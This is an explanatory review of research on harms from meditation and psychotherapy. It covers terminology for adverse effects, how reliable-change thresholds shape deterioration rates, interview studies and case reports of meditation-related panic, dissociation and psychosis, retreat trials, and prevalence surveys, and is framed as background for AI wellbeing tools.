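# Harms of Meditation and Psychotherapy, and What They Imply for AI Wellbeing Tools

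## What counts as harm from meditation or therapy?

Meditation is a family of exercises that train attention and awareness. Psychotherapy treats psychological problems through conversation and structured exercises with a trained professional. Both help many people but leave some worse off: more anxious, overwhelmed by old memories, unable to work for a time, or dissociated, meaning they feel detached from themselves, their body, their feelings or their surroundings. There is still dispute about how common such cases are and how many of them the practice itself causes. That dispute now extends to AI wellbeing tools, which are AI systems, specialised or general, that suggest or lead introspective or emotional practices. An introspective practice is any exercise that directs attention to one's own thoughts, feelings, body or memories, such as meditation, journaling or revisiting a painful event.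 AI wellbeing tools offer many of the same exercises as meditation and psychotherapy, usually with no teacher or therapist present.

### The main forms of practice

In focused attention, the meditator attends to one object, often the breath, and returns to it whenever the mind wanders. In open monitoring, the meditator notices sounds, thoughts and moods as they come and lets them pass, without focusing on any one object. In compassion practice, the meditator deliberately evokes goodwill towards themselves, friends, strangers and eventually people they dislike, often by silently repeating phrases. Many courses combine all three.

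*Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* (Baer, Crane and colleagues, 2019) divides mindfulness into a "what" (attention to present experience) and a "how" (curiosity, acceptance and friendliness). The "how" seems to matter for safety. The paper cites studies in which people with high present-moment awareness had less depression, worry and substance use only if that awareness was also nonjudgmental or nonreactive. Someone who learns to watch their distress closely but without kindness may gain nothing or feel worse.

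A mindfulness-based programme is a structured course of mindfulness training, typically eight weeks long and led by a teacher. The original, mindfulness-based stress reduction, enrolled adults with stress, pain and illness. Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy adapts it, mainly to prevent relapse in people with recurrent depression. Participants meditate formally and practise mindfulness while eating or washing dishes. After each exercise, the teacher leads a discussion of what they noticed. Hanssen, Scheepbouwer and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Adverse or therapeutic* that this discussion and the gradual lengthening of the exercises might help prevent adverse effects.

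Silent retreats involve little talking and many more hours of practice. Apps offer recorded guidance in sessions of perhaps ten or twenty minutes, usually with no instructor. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that users of one app averaged 3.8 hours of meditation in a two-week trial and 1.3 hours in a four-week trial. They contrast this with an eight-week course whose participants averaged more than 32 hours of formal and informal practice. A ten-day retreat with ten hours of sitting a day comes to 100 hours. A finding about meditation at one of these doses may not hold at another.

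Talking therapies vary just as widely. In cognitive behavioural therapy, the client and therapist test and change unhelpful beliefs and habits. A common component is exposure, in which the client faces what they fear. Psychodynamic therapy examines recurring patterns that often began in early relationships. Interpersonal therapy focuses on present relationships and losses, systemic therapy focuses on the family or couple as a unit, and humanistic therapies focus on the client's own experience and growth. Dialectical behaviour therapy and acceptance and commitment therapy include mindfulness exercises, but Baer and colleagues don't class them as mindfulness-based programmes because they rely less on formal meditation and combine it with many other techniques.

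### Words for what goes wrong

*Assessing the unwanted* (Herzog, Lauff and colleagues, 2019) found that researchers used "side effects", "negative effects", "adverse events", "harm", "mistakes" and several other terms as synonyms. The literature also often conflates what happened, what the person believes about it, and what caused it. The terms below keep these separate.

| Term | Meaning | Example from a mindfulness course |
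|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | Any unfavourable occurrence during a treatment or practice, whatever its cause | A participant stops sleeping in week three, after her father's death |
| Serious adverse event | An event such as death, a suicide attempt, hospital admission or lasting disability | An admission to a psychiatric ward, again whatever the cause |
| Adverse experience | A distressing experience that a person reports during a practice or attributes to it, with the cause left open | A participant reports that a breathing exercise set off a panic attack |
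| Adverse effect | A harm that the practice caused | Panic attacks that would not have happened without the course |
| Deterioration | A worsening of measured symptoms beyond a stated threshold between two points in time | A large rise in an anxiety score between the first week and the last |
| Lack of benefit | No meaningful improvement | The same anxiety score at both ends |
| Malpractice | Incorrect or improper delivery of a treatment | A teacher presses a participant to sit through a flashback |

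Beloborodova and colleagues make the same distinction between adverse experience and adverse effect, and reserve "effect" for cases with strong evidence of cause. Most authors use the term more loosely. In *Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, Klatte, Strauss and colleagues (2018) deliberately count non-response, deterioration and adverse events all as "adverse effects". They report that up to half of psychotherapy patients show no clinically significant change, while estimates for treatment failure, worsening, new symptoms and other adverse events range from about 5% to 20%, so a reader who takes "adverse effects" to mean injury will badly misjudge the risk.

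Lack of benefit differs from harm in a simple way. As Baer and colleagues put it, an unhelpful programme fails to stop a decline that was already under way, whereas a harmful one makes matters worse than they would otherwise have been. (A year in a useless therapy also costs money and delays a better one. These definitions leave that loss out.)

Malpractice needs its own category because it has a different remedy from side effects. Herzog and colleagues use "side effect" only for the unwanted results of therapy that a competent therapist delivered correctly, and they list malpractice and unethical conduct separately. Better training and supervision can reduce malpractice but cannot remove the side effects of good practice, so patients need to be warned about those before they agree to start.

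Any count of adverse events also depends on how researchers look for them. In active monitoring, researchers ask every participant about specific harms at set times instead of waiting for complaints.

### When distress is part of the treatment

Therapists expect some treatments to cause temporary distress. A client with obsessive-compulsive disorder may touch a dirty floor and then not wash, and a client with post-traumatic stress may recount the trauma in detail. Both will probably feel dreadful for a while. Baer and colleagues note that behavioural experiments, in which clients act against a feared belief to see what happens, tend to fail when they provoke too little anxiety, because the client then learns little about what they can do. They also cite a study of prolonged exposure for post-traumatic stress in which a minority of patients got temporarily worse. Those patients were no more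 likely to drop out than the others, and they benefited as much by the end.

Mindfulness teachers take a similar view. Several programmes ask participants to think of a problem and observe the feelings that come with it. The rationale is that avoiding and suppressing feelings does damage. A good deal of evidence supports this, but Baer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the exercise separately from the rest of the course. In *Frequency of Self-reported Unpleasant Events and Harm in a Mindfulness-Based Program* (2020), Baer, Crane and colleagues surveyed 84 schoolteachers and 74 university students after an eight-week course. About two-thirds of each group reported unpleasant experiences with the practice. The survey asked about harm separately.

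Baer and colleagues (2019) define harm by four conditions: the person's symptoms or functioning are worse than before the programme, the worsening is sustained, the programme is responsible for it, and it is more severe than it would have been without the programme. Nobody has set how long worsening must last to count as sustained. Duration cannot be the only test, because a psychotic episode that ends in hospital after one night is short but plainly harmful. The paper also describes a severity scale that handles such cases better. Its five levels are mild events without consequences, distressing events, events that call for countermeasures, events that cause lasting damage, and events that threaten life or require a hospital stay. Baer and colleagues count the last three levels as harm.

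Functional impairment, meaning a reduced ability to work, study, care for oneself or relate to others, is probably the most useful single marker of harm, because it distinguishes a brief unpleasant experience from one that disrupts someone's work for a month. In *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs*, Britton, Lindahl and colleagues (2021) developed an interview covering 44 possible experiences. For each one, an independent assessor asked separately whether it occurred, whether it was causally linked to the practice, how long it lasted, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant, and how it affected functioning. Of 96 people who had taken an eight-week course, 83% reported at least one "side effect". This is not a rate of harm, because it includes any experience linked to the practice, even if it was pleasant or did not impair functioning.

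What counts as harm also depends on how people judge their own experience. *Prevalence of meditation related adverse effects in a population based sample*, a survey of the US population by Goldberg and colleagues (2021), found that people who reported adverse effects were as glad to have meditated as people who reported none. This counts against treating every difficult experience as an injury, but someone can be glad to have learned meditation and still have been harmed by it, for example by losing two weeks of work. People's judgments also depend on the framework they bring. In *The varieties of contemplative experience*, Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017) point out that clinical researchers and scholars of religion often describe overlapping phenomena, which clinical researchers classify as side effects and scholars of religion classify as spiritual or mystical experiences.

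Whether a painful exercise counts as harm also depends on what the person is used to and what they hope to gain. Someone with severe depression may find it no worse than an ordinary day, and worth it, while a healthy person who signed up for personal growth may find the same pain far out of proportion to what they hoped to gain.

### How much change is real change

Deterioration is a less objective measure than it looks, because the scores it rests on vary. Someone who fills in the same anxiety questionnaire on two Mondays will seldom get the same total, even if nothing in their life has changed. In *Clinical Significance*, Jacobson and Truax (1991) set out the reliable change index, which is still the standard way to distinguish real change from this variation. They wanted to know what happened to individual clients, which group averages hide.

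The reasoning, which Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, lays out step by step, starts from the idea that every observed score is a true score plus some error. The typical size of that error depends on how much people's scores vary (the standard deviation, SD) and on the test's reliability, r, which would be 1 for a perfectly consistent test:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)

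A change score contains two such errors, one from each occasion, so its typical error is larger by a factor of √2:

standard error of the difference = SD × √(2(1 − r))

The index is the person's change in units of that error:

reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) ÷ (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

If nothing had really changed, 95% of values on the reliable change index would fall between −1.96 and +1.96. By convention, a value outside that range counts as real change. Whether a positive value means improvement or deterioration depends on the scale. People within the range are classed as "indeterminate" because they may still have changed.

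If a symptom scale has an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √0.2, or about 4.5 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the threshold: a person must worsen by about 8.8 points to count as reliably worse. If the reliability is 0.8, the threshold rises to 12.4. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025) used an SD of 4 and a reliability of 0.84 for a common depression questionnaire, and got a threshold of 4.4 points.

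Beloborodova and colleagues used a much lower threshold in their app studies: 3 points, on scales whose SD in the general population is 10. They based it on estimates of the smallest difference that matters to patients, which is a legitimate consideration but doesn't show whether a change exceeds measurement error. On the scale in the worked example, a 3-point rise is 0.67 standard errors. About a quarter of people whose condition had not changed would reach that threshold by chance, compared with 2.5% for the 8.8-point threshold. In the app studies, the 3-point threshold was closer to the reliable-change threshold because participants' scores varied less. The published figures for anxiety imply a reliable-change threshold of around 7 points in the first trial and 4 in the second.

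The choice of threshold affects how many people count as worse. With the 3-point threshold, about 11% of app users got worse on depression and about the same share on anxiety. Beloborodova and colleagues compare this with the 2% to 6% in Baer and colleagues' study of teachers and students, which used a threshold of about one standard deviation. The people and the courses also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. *Measuring group‑ and individual‑level change of FACIT- fatigue, NFLymSI-18 and PROMIS fatigue* (2026) avoids this problem by applying two thresholds to the same lymphoma patients. On one short fatigue scale, 20.2% had worsened by the usual 95% standard and 31.5% by a looser 68% standard.

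Neither kind of threshold is correct in every case. A strict threshold guards against overstating improvement, but it can understate harm because it classes people with moderate worsening as indeterminate. A lower threshold can be justified when the stakes are high, and the depression-screening trial counted a one-point rise on its question about suicidal thoughts. Researchers also disagree about which measure of reliability to use for r. Many use internal consistency (how well a test's items agree with one another on one occasion) because it is easy to obtain. McAleavey's *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index* argues, according to Blampied, that only agreement between two sittings a short time apart is suitable. A published rate of deterioration is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale, threshold and reliability figure used.

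Even a well-chosen threshold can miss what patients mean by getting worse. For *Deterioration in mental health*, Låver, McAleavey and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 outpatients in Norway, who described exhaustion from constantly guarding against the next bad spell and sometimes hid their symptoms from others and from themselves. A person who hides symptoms may score well while getting worse. Scores may also overstate decline. Låver and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients with poor scores after therapy had become more aware of their problems, which may explain some of the apparent decline.

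### Why timing and testimony do not establish cause

Even a large, lasting and disabling change may not have been caused by the treatment. *No pain, no gain revisited* (2024) gives two other explanations. Some patients are already in decline when they start treatment, and others lose a job or a partner during it. A before-and-after comparison can also hide harm. People tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would have moved back towards their usual state anyway, so scores could improve even if the treatment was mildly harmful.

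The person's own account has a related weakness. Someone who panics while meditating doesn't know whether they would have panicked that evening anyway. Beloborodova and colleagues found that app users who had done almost no meditation reported such experiences about as often as those who had meditated. People's accounts are still evidence, and they are stronger evidence when a symptom starts with the practice, stops when the person stops and returns when they resume. But a count of the experiences people attribute to a practice is only a count of adverse experiences, because some of them might have happened without it.

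A comparison group provides an estimate of what would have happened without the meditation or therapy. If 12 of every 100 people deteriorate during a course, and 12 of every 100 on a waiting list deteriorate over the same weeks, the course has added nothing to the total. If only 5 on the waiting list deteriorate, the course has added 7 cases per 100, and if 20 do, it has prevented 8. This comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike at the start, and random assignment is the best way to make them so. Klatte and colleagues therefore restrict their review to randomised trials, though they acknowledge that such trials may miss harms that appear late.

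Equal totals do not prove that nobody came to harm, either. A course could push a few people into crisis and prevent a relapse in the same number, and the totals would still match. Some outcomes are also too rare to study this way. Allison, Looi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mostly harmless* that a trial would have to be impossibly large to detect an effect of psychotherapy on suicide. For the rarest and most serious events, investigators have to judge each case from the sequence of symptoms, the person's history and whatever else was happening in their life.

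## What goes wrong in meditation, and how does it unfold?

Trials can show whether a meditation course leaves more people worse off than a waiting list does, but they seldom record what the bad experiences are like, when they start or how they end. Most of what researchers know about these details comes from interviews and case reports. The fullest set of interviews comes from a Brown University team that includes Jared Lindahl, a scholar of religion, and Willoughby Britton, a clinical psychologist. Their main paper is *The varieties of contemplative experience*.

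### Sixty meditators in difficulty

Lindahl and colleagues deliberately looked for meditators who had run into trouble. They started with experienced teachers from respected meditation centres, who passed the study's contact details to students with notable or difficult experiences. Many of those students passed the details on to others. Of the 73 meditators they interviewed, the team excluded 13: five whose practice was too mixed to classify, four who reported no difficulties, and four whose experiences had another sufficient explanation. That left 20 people from each of three traditions, Theravāda (the home of Vipassana, or insight practice), Zen and Tibetan Buddhism. Few were novices; about 60% taught meditation, and 43% had more than 10,000 hours of practice. The team also interviewed 32 "experts", teachers and clinicians who described what they had seen in their students or patients.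 Eleven of these experts were also among the 60 meditators.

The team chose only people who had had difficulties, so the study can't be used to estimate how many meditators have them. Its percentages apply only to people with difficulties, and even for them the figures are rough, because interviewers asked open questions and people may have had symptoms they didn't mention.

From the transcripts the team drew up 59 categories of experience in seven domains. The average meditator reported about 20 of them.

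| Domain | Share reporting any | Examples, with the share of the 60 meditators |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 100% | Fear, panic or paranoia (82%); positive emotion, including bliss (75%); return of traumatic memories (43%) |
| Thinking | 93% | Changed worldview (48%); delusional, irrational or paranormal beliefs (47%); changes in concentration, planning or memory (33%) |
| Social life | 90% | Social impairment (50%); trouble readjusting after a retreat (47%); impairment at work (42%) |
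| Body | 88% | Surges of "energy" (63%); changes in sleep (62%); involuntary movements (37%) |
| Motivation | 82% | Changed goals (78%); loss of pleasure or drive (18%) |
| Perception | 78% | Hallucinations, visions or illusions (42%); seeing lights (33%); oversensitivity (28%) |
| Sense of self | 75% | Blurred boundary between self and world (53%); loss of the sense of being the one who acts (25%) |

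When the experts spoke about other people, they brought up 56 of the 59 categories, so the list is less likely to reflect only the quirks of 60 individuals.

The difficulties could start at almost any point in a person's practice. Seven people had them within their first ten days, and a quarter first had them after more than ten years. For 72%, they began during or just after a retreat. When they began, 41% of people were meditating ten or more hours a day, but another 25% were meditating an hour or less, which is close to the amount in an ordinary mindfulness course.

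These difficulties lasted a median of one to three years, with a range from a few days to over a decade. Nearly three-quarters of the meditators had moderate or severe impairment in some part of life, where "moderate" meant losing at least a quarter of their usual functioning for a time, or needing outpatient treatment. Suicidality affected 17%, and 17% were hospitalized.

Lindahl and colleagues judged whether meditation was responsible using criteria that drug regulators apply to individual cases. About 60% of the meditators said their symptoms eased when they practised less, and about as many said the symptoms came back when they resumed. These answers depend on the memory of people who nearly all blamed meditation already, and the team included in the study only those who met at least two of the criteria. The team reasonably concludes that at least some of these experiences probably had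 something to do with meditation.

### Panic, sleeplessness and old memories

Fear was the most common complaint. It was sometimes a reaction to another strange change and sometimes had no object. It was often part of a wider pattern of over-arousal, with racing thoughts, less sleep and appetite, difficulty tolerating sound and light, and sensations like electric currents running through the body, which in some people were strong enough to jerk their limbs.

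The loss of sleep surprised Britton in an earlier study too. According to Psychotherapy Networker's *Is Meditation as Safe as We Think?*, she expected meditators to sleep better but found insomnia, considered the experiment a failure and withheld the results until 2010, when she began to hear similar stories.

Pleasant states could be part of the same pattern. Three-quarters of the Brown sample reported positive emotion, some of it bliss or euphoria. In some cases depression or agitation followed. In others the euphoria escalated until it resembled mania or psychosis, and the person often needed hospital care. Feeling very good during a retreat is therefore weak evidence that a person is well, particularly if they have stopped sleeping.

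Traumatic memories returned in 43% of the sample. People with no trauma history also described a surge of emotionally charged material, sometimes as their bodies released long-held tension. Britton says in Brown University's *Making mindfulness meditation more helpful* (2021) that reliving a trauma may heal some people and destabilise others.

### Changes in the self and in perception

Many Buddhist practices aim to loosen the ordinary sense of self, so teachers see some of what clinicians would call dissociation as success. In the interviews, the most common change was that the line between self and world blurred. Some people felt themselves expand and merge with their surroundings. Reactions to blurred boundaries ranged from mild curiosity to joy to terror. Others lost the feeling that they were the ones walking or speaking, or that their thoughts belonged to them. A quarter lost a more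 basic sense of self, to the point of feeling that they no longer existed or that other people couldn't see them. Seventeen percent became emotionally flat, and some of them felt nothing at all.

Perceptual changes often began harmlessly, with brighter colours or a lighter visual field, and progressed to points of light. Some meditators whose practice emphasised that experience is fleeting saw objects dissolve. Visions were usually brief and confined to the meditation session. Oversensitivity was a particular problem after intensive practice, because people who had coped well with it in a silent hall had to return to traffic, colleagues and family.

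All of this can happen outside a Buddhist setting. In *Mindfulness Teacher Trainees' Experiences (MTTE)*, Jönhagen, Wood and colleagues (2024) followed 13 people who were training to teach secular mindfulness and had little or no exposure to Buddhist teaching. Most meditated for 20 to 40 minutes at a time. They wrote online reports every fortnight for up to four months, 77 in all. Most of the trainees described intense experiences, unpleasant ones outnumbered pleasant ones, and in a few people the experiences resembled psychotic symptoms. The researchers asked specifically for anything intense, puzzling or disturbing, so the reports would have included more of these experiences than an ordinary diary. Four of the 13 had also scored well above the rest on a questionnaire about traits linked to psychosis.

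### Delusion-like ideas

Beliefs were the hardest category to define in the original interviews, because some that would alarm a psychiatrist, such as knowledge of a past life, are respectable within Buddhism. Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues (2025) returned to this category in *I was trying to save the world*, calling the beliefs "delusion-like" to leave open whether they are delusions. They added eight meditators who followed the Vipassana teacher S. N. Goenka, making 68 in total.

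Of these, 33 reported at least one delusion-like idea. Thirteen believed they had received special knowledge. Nine had ideas about death or dying, such as believing they were already dead, and eight thought that particular people meant them harm. Seven had grandiose ideas, often that they were enlightened or chosen to save humanity. Smaller numbers felt that an outside force controlled them, or took ordinary events as personal messages.

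The ideas stayed within meditation for six of the 33 people and continued outside it for the other 27. Twenty-two people had distress or disrupted behaviour. Eight left a retreat or had to leave. Nine received antipsychotic medication, nine received another psychiatric drug, six were diagnosed with a mental illness, and four were admitted to hospital. These counts come from the paper's itemised results; its discussion gives 11 on antipsychotics, eight diagnosed and five admitted, with no explanation for the difference. The counts are minimums, since not every participant was asked about every outcome. Sixteen said they kept meditating, and three said they stopped.

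A psychiatric history was about as common among participants with delusion-like ideas (10 of 33) as among those without (10 of 35). Such ideas can therefore occur in people with no known history. But these figures are little help in judging whether a history raises the risk, because the team had already excluded anyone whose earlier condition could explain everything they reported.

Psychiatrists have described more severe episodes in case reports. *Meditation-induced psychosis* (Sharma, Mahapatra and Gupta, 2019) reviews 28 published cases. Half were acute psychosis and seven were schizophrenia. Fourteen of the 28 cases had another likely trigger, such as insomnia, lack of food, drugs or earlier mental illness.

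Some of these cases could be coincidence. Jönhagen and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that about 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, if a million people each attended a ten-day retreat, about seven would develop a psychotic disorder during the retreat by chance. So 28 reports, collected from around the world, cannot by themselves show that meditation causes psychosis.

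Coincidence is a much weaker explanation for the case in *Meditation-Induced Psychosis: Trigger and Recurrence* (Joshi, Manandhar and Sharma, 2021). The patient first heard voices and believed that people were persecuting him after ten days of intensive Vipassana. He recovered within a month and stayed well without medication for about nine years. Then, assuming the danger had passed, he signed up for a 20-day course. On day 16 he began to say that others were trying to harm him. At home he accused his wife of poisoning his food, and he spent ten days in hospital before the symptoms cleared. If he had been going to relapse once at a random time in those nine years, the chance of it happening in a given 20-day period would have been about 0.6%. Doctors tend to write up the most striking cases, and Joshi and colleagues rate the link as only "possible" on a standard scale for drug reactions.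 Even so, the recurrence makes this one of the more persuasive reports.

It is harder to say which part of the course caused the harm, because the man meditated for about 18 hours a day, ate once, slept four or five hours and spoke to nobody. *Psychosis Triggered by Intensive Meditation* (Galvao de Oliveira, 2025) describes a 31-year-old woman in London who became psychotic three days into a seven-day retreat. She saw faces turn demonic and believed that only her death could save her family. She recovered within six days on a low dose of an antipsychotic. However, she had also had a drug-induced psychosis six years earlier.

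Some people have fallen ill after meditating outside a retreat. *Meditation as a Therapy or a Threat* describes a 44-year-old shopkeeper with no psychiatric history who fell ill after a month of long hours at local meditation classes. Goud's *Meditation: A Double-Edged Sword* (2022) describes a woman who practised excessively without any guidance and spent most of her time in one room. Her mother and an uncle had both had psychosis.

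### What a retreat adds

Besides long and frequent meditation sessions, retreats involve silence, few distractions, short nights and often a new diet, according to *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* (Pauly, Bergmann and colleagues, 2022). Retreat-goers in that paper's survey reported more unpleasant experiences, though not more severe ones, and some may have gone on retreat to get help with difficulties they already had. Solomonova and colleagues point out that isolation and reduced sensory input can produce hallucinations and delusions in people who aren't meditating. Silence also leaves a participant who has a frightening idea without a friend at hand to tell them it makes no sense.

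Early retreat research had no comparison group. Shapiro (1992) studied 27 Vipassana meditators. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, 63% reported at least one challenging experience and two stopped meditating because of severe effects. Lindahl and colleagues add that one participant was hospitalised with psychosis.

Hadash, Veksler and colleagues (2024), in *Peak Experiences During Insight Mindfulness Meditation Retreats*, compared 96 adults who had registered for six-day Vipassana retreats with 47 people who carried on with daily life. They chose the 47 from a pool of 543 people in the same meditation community to be similar to the retreat group in age and experience. Seventeen kinds of intense experience, mainly pleasant ones such as unusual peace, were more common on retreat. Fourteen others, mostly unpleasant ones such as flashbacks and overwhelming sadness, occurred at similar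 rates in both groups. Two weeks later, participants judged that all the pleasant experiences and most of the unpleasant ones had done them more good than harm.

Two further papers report on this design. *The Effects of Intensive Mindfulness Meditation Training on Mental Health* found that reliable deterioration was no more common after the retreats than among the controls, and that depression improved. *Mental Health Symptoms Do Not Increase Risk for Distressing Experiences* found that retreats were associated with more distressing experiences than daily life only among people who arrived with fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety.

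This is the best available evidence on what an ordinary short retreat does to the people who choose one, and it should temper the impression the interviews give. But the participants chose the retreat themselves, so the groups may have differed in ways that matching on age and experience didn't account for. The sample was also small. If 20% of controls and 30% of retreat participants had an unpleasant experience, a study of this size would detect the difference only about one time in four. And if a retreat triggered psychosis in one person in a thousand, there would be a 9% chance of seeing at least one case among 96 people.

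Six days on retreat can be good for most people who choose it, while meditating 18 hours a day for over two weeks, on little food and sleep, is dangerous for a few, so the trial and the case reports don't really contradict each other. A researcher quoted in Spoon's *Research Suggests Common Mindfulness Program Unlikely to Cause Harm* warns against using results from intensive practice to judge the harm of eight-week courses, or the other way round.

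### How meditation might cause harm

According to one proposed mechanism, people avoid painful memories by staying busy and distracted, and meditation removes those distractions. Meditators try to keep their attention on whatever comes up, so when a painful memory surfaces, they feel the bodily alarm that comes with it. If they can stay with the memory until the alarm subsides, they may learn that the memory is bearable, as in exposure therapy. If the alarm is too strong, or they stop at its peak, they may become more afraid of the memory than before.

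The evidence for this is mixed. In a study summarised by the American Mindfulness Research Association, Aizik-Reebs, Shoham and Bernstein (2021) sampled beginners' experiences during a mindfulness course. Moments of anxiety and low mood were common but didn't predict lasting harm. About a quarter of participants finished in a worse mood than they began, possibly because they were facing problems they had avoided, but the study had no control group. The retreat trial had a control group, and flashbacks were no more frequent on retreat than at home. They should have been more frequent on retreat if silent practice regularly brought buried memories to the surface. This may still happen in some people with a trauma history, and a comparison of whole groups could miss it.

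Another explanation is that meditation may push arousal too high or too low. Several interviewees linked their trouble to striving hard for concentration or insight. On this account, effort raises arousal, which cuts sleep, and lost sleep makes the nervous system more excitable still. Lindahl and colleagues suggest that reduced sensory input adds to the problem because the brain may compensate by becoming more sensitive, until it produces lights or sounds of its own. They proposed this model to explain the lights and only speculate that it extends to other symptoms. Arousal might also fall too far. People who get very good at damping their reactions may lose pleasure and motivation too, which would explain the flatness and detachment that some interviewees described. Britton's insomnia finding is consistent with the idea that meditation can raise arousal. The evidence for the rest is mainly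 parallels with sensory deprivation and other conditions, and what meditators remember.

A third idea is that benefits reverse at higher doses, as Britton argued in *Can mindfulness be too much of a good thing?* (2019). The paper is one of 156 in *Scientific Articles*, a bibliography from Cheetah House, which she founded to help meditators in difficulty. Noticing one's heartbeat may help a person catch stress early, for instance, but being unable to stop noticing it is a familiar part of panic. Similarly, distance from one's emotions is calming in small amounts but becomes dissociation in large ones.

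This is plausible and consistent with the concentration of cases around retreats. But retreats change people's sleep, food and company as well as how much they meditate, and a quarter of the Brown sample had difficulties while practicing an hour a day or less. The six-day retreats, which must have involved far more practice than most people do in a week, left participants better off on average. A proper test would randomly assign people to different amounts of practice while keeping their sleep and social contact steady, which none of the retreat studies described above did.

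Other proposals are biochemical. Joshi and colleagues mention rises in dopamine and other neurotransmitters during meditation, but they report no measurements of these in their patient.

### Traditional classifications and the role of teachers

Buddhist writers recorded these states long before psychologists did. Tibetan texts call them *nyams*, or meditation experiences, which include bliss, visions, pain, anger and paranoia. Düdjom Lingpa, a nineteenth-century Tibetan author, describes meditators who are convinced that everyone is gossiping about them and who feel compelled to read omens into birdsong. These experiences closely resemble what psychiatrists call delusions of persecution and of reference. Zen has terms for *makyō*, which are mostly perceptual disturbances, and for a prolonged condition called Zen sickness. The *Śūraṅgama Sūtra* lists 50 deceptive states that can arise in concentration.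 Theravāda teachers use the term "corruptions of insight" for blissful episodes that meditators mistake for awakening.

These classifications don't treat every difficulty as progress. The sixth-century master Zhiyi traced illness in meditators to causes including bad diet, incorrect practice and demons, and prescribed breathing exercises and medicine as well as doctrine, according to a review of *Meditation Sickness* (2026) in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle. The sourcebook, edited by the historian C. Pierce Salguero, also retells an early scripture in which monks meditate on the repulsiveness of the body until a number of them kill themselves or ask someone else to kill them. The Buddha responds by teaching a different exercise, mindfulness of breathing, that includes joy. One contributor, the scholar-monk Bhikkhu Anālayo, reads the story as a warning against giving generalised instructions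 to inexperienced and unsupervised people.

In practice, teachers make this classification, and they disagree. Ten of the 33 experts in Solomonova and colleagues' analysis had seen delusion-like ideas in students or clients. Most treated these ideas as a reason for close monitoring or immediate action, but three regarded some of them as normal in context. Teachers disagree about other symptoms too. They will advise a frightened student to continue if they believe the fear marks a stage on the path, but to rest if they think it is a sign of strain.

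In the original study, 97% of meditators and 97% of experts mentioned the relationship with a teacher as an influence on how things went. Supportive teachers helped, while absent or unsympathetic ones made things worse. Having a teacher didn't prevent trouble, since 75% of the meditators were working with one when it began.

The case histories in Solomonova and colleagues show how much a single response to a distressed meditator can matter. A woman on her first retreat, a ten-day course on emptiness, became frightened and thought that the teacher had a special message for her. When she asked him whether she was going crazy, he told her to keep meditating on emptiness, with the intention of benefiting everyone. On the way home, road signs seemed to address her personally, and three days later she was in hospital. She resumed practice after three weeks, and the paranoia returned within about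 three days.

In another case, a 23-year-old man on a Goenka retreat came to believe that it was all a test of his enlightenment. A teacher suggested hospital, and an assistant drove him there but let him decide whether to go in. He thought this was part of the test and refused. The staff let him rejoin the retreat and later let him drive other participants home. His passengers became so uneasy that they asked to get out. His ideas faded over six months without medication.

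A Zen monastery responded more firmly to a man with bipolar disorder who had roared at a nun during a sitting. A monk walked him to his car, and the monastery told him to come back only when he was stable and had a psychiatrist's note. He stayed away for 25 years and now practises more gently, without ill effects. Nobody knows how any of the three would have fared with a different response, and no trial has compared different ways of responding.

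Other people also matter after the crisis. In *Intense Meditation-Related Experiences (IMREs) and Perceived Impacts on Self and Worldview*, Wood, Kock and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 meditators whose experiences had become central to how they saw themselves. A few understood at once what had happened to them. Most came to understand it gradually, through conversation, while some kept quiet. Confiding in someone also carries a risk, because therapists and doctors may dismiss a complaint or interpret it as a sign that the treatment is working, as Britton notes in the Brown University article.

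Teachers and clinicians in the Brown interviews said they decided whether to step in by considering the content of the experience, how long it lasted, how far it disrupted the person's life, whether it fitted the person's culture, and whether the person could still doubt it. The ability to doubt may have saved one meditator's life. He had spent years following an "energy" that moved his body and that he regarded as a spiritual guide. One evening it lifted him out of the bath and walked him to a second-floor balcony, where he felt his leg rise towards the edge. He realised that it wanted to fly and didn't know that he couldn't. He pulled back, trembling, and concluded that he could not always trust it.

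## How many meditators report harm?

Surveys and interviews after courses give a better idea than the Brown interviews of how common difficulties are, but their published rates range from about 1% to nearly 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked and counted.

### One group of meditators, five rates

Van Dam, Targett and colleagues (2025), in *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects*, asked 886 American meditators about their experiences in several ways. Of these meditators, 96.6% reported an unusual experience, 78.3% ticked at least one item on a checklist of specific symptoms, and 58.4% reported an adverse effect on a separate inventory. Only 31.4% said they had had a challenging, difficult or distressing experience, and 9.1% reported functional impairment because of adverse effects.

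The 96.6% measures how many meditators had unusual experiences, not how many were harmed. Scimex's press summary, *Greater awareness on risks and benefits of meditation needed*, gives incredible bliss and a change in the sense of self as examples, and some people meditate to find these. An "adverse effect" on the inventory meant anything unpleasant or harmful, whether physical, psychological or social, which could include sore knees as well as panic. The 9.1% comes closest to what most people would call harm. Van Dam makes a similar distinction in the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?*, where distress that disrupts daily life is "a red flag".

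*Development and Validation of the Inventory of Meditation Experiences (IME)* (2024) screened more than 3,000 people to find 886 who covered the main types of practice and levels of experience. This range helps in comparing kinds of meditators. But if experienced meditators are overrepresented, the rates describe a more practised group than the average American who has tried meditation.

Goldberg and colleagues' survey is closer to that average. They recruited 953 adults who roughly matched the US population on age, gender and race, and asked whether they had ever tried meditation, "even just once". About half had, and 434 of those completed a second survey with the same checklist and a similar general question. On the general question, 32.3% said yes, and 10.6% reported some impairment. Both figures are close to Van Dam and colleagues' results.

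The checklist results are much further apart, at 50.0% and 78.3%. Meditation experience probably explains only part of the gap, because the 50.0% rose to just 52.8% when Goldberg and colleagues left out people with ten hours of practice or less. One guess is that going through a long inventory of unusual experiences helped people remember more when they filled in the checklist.

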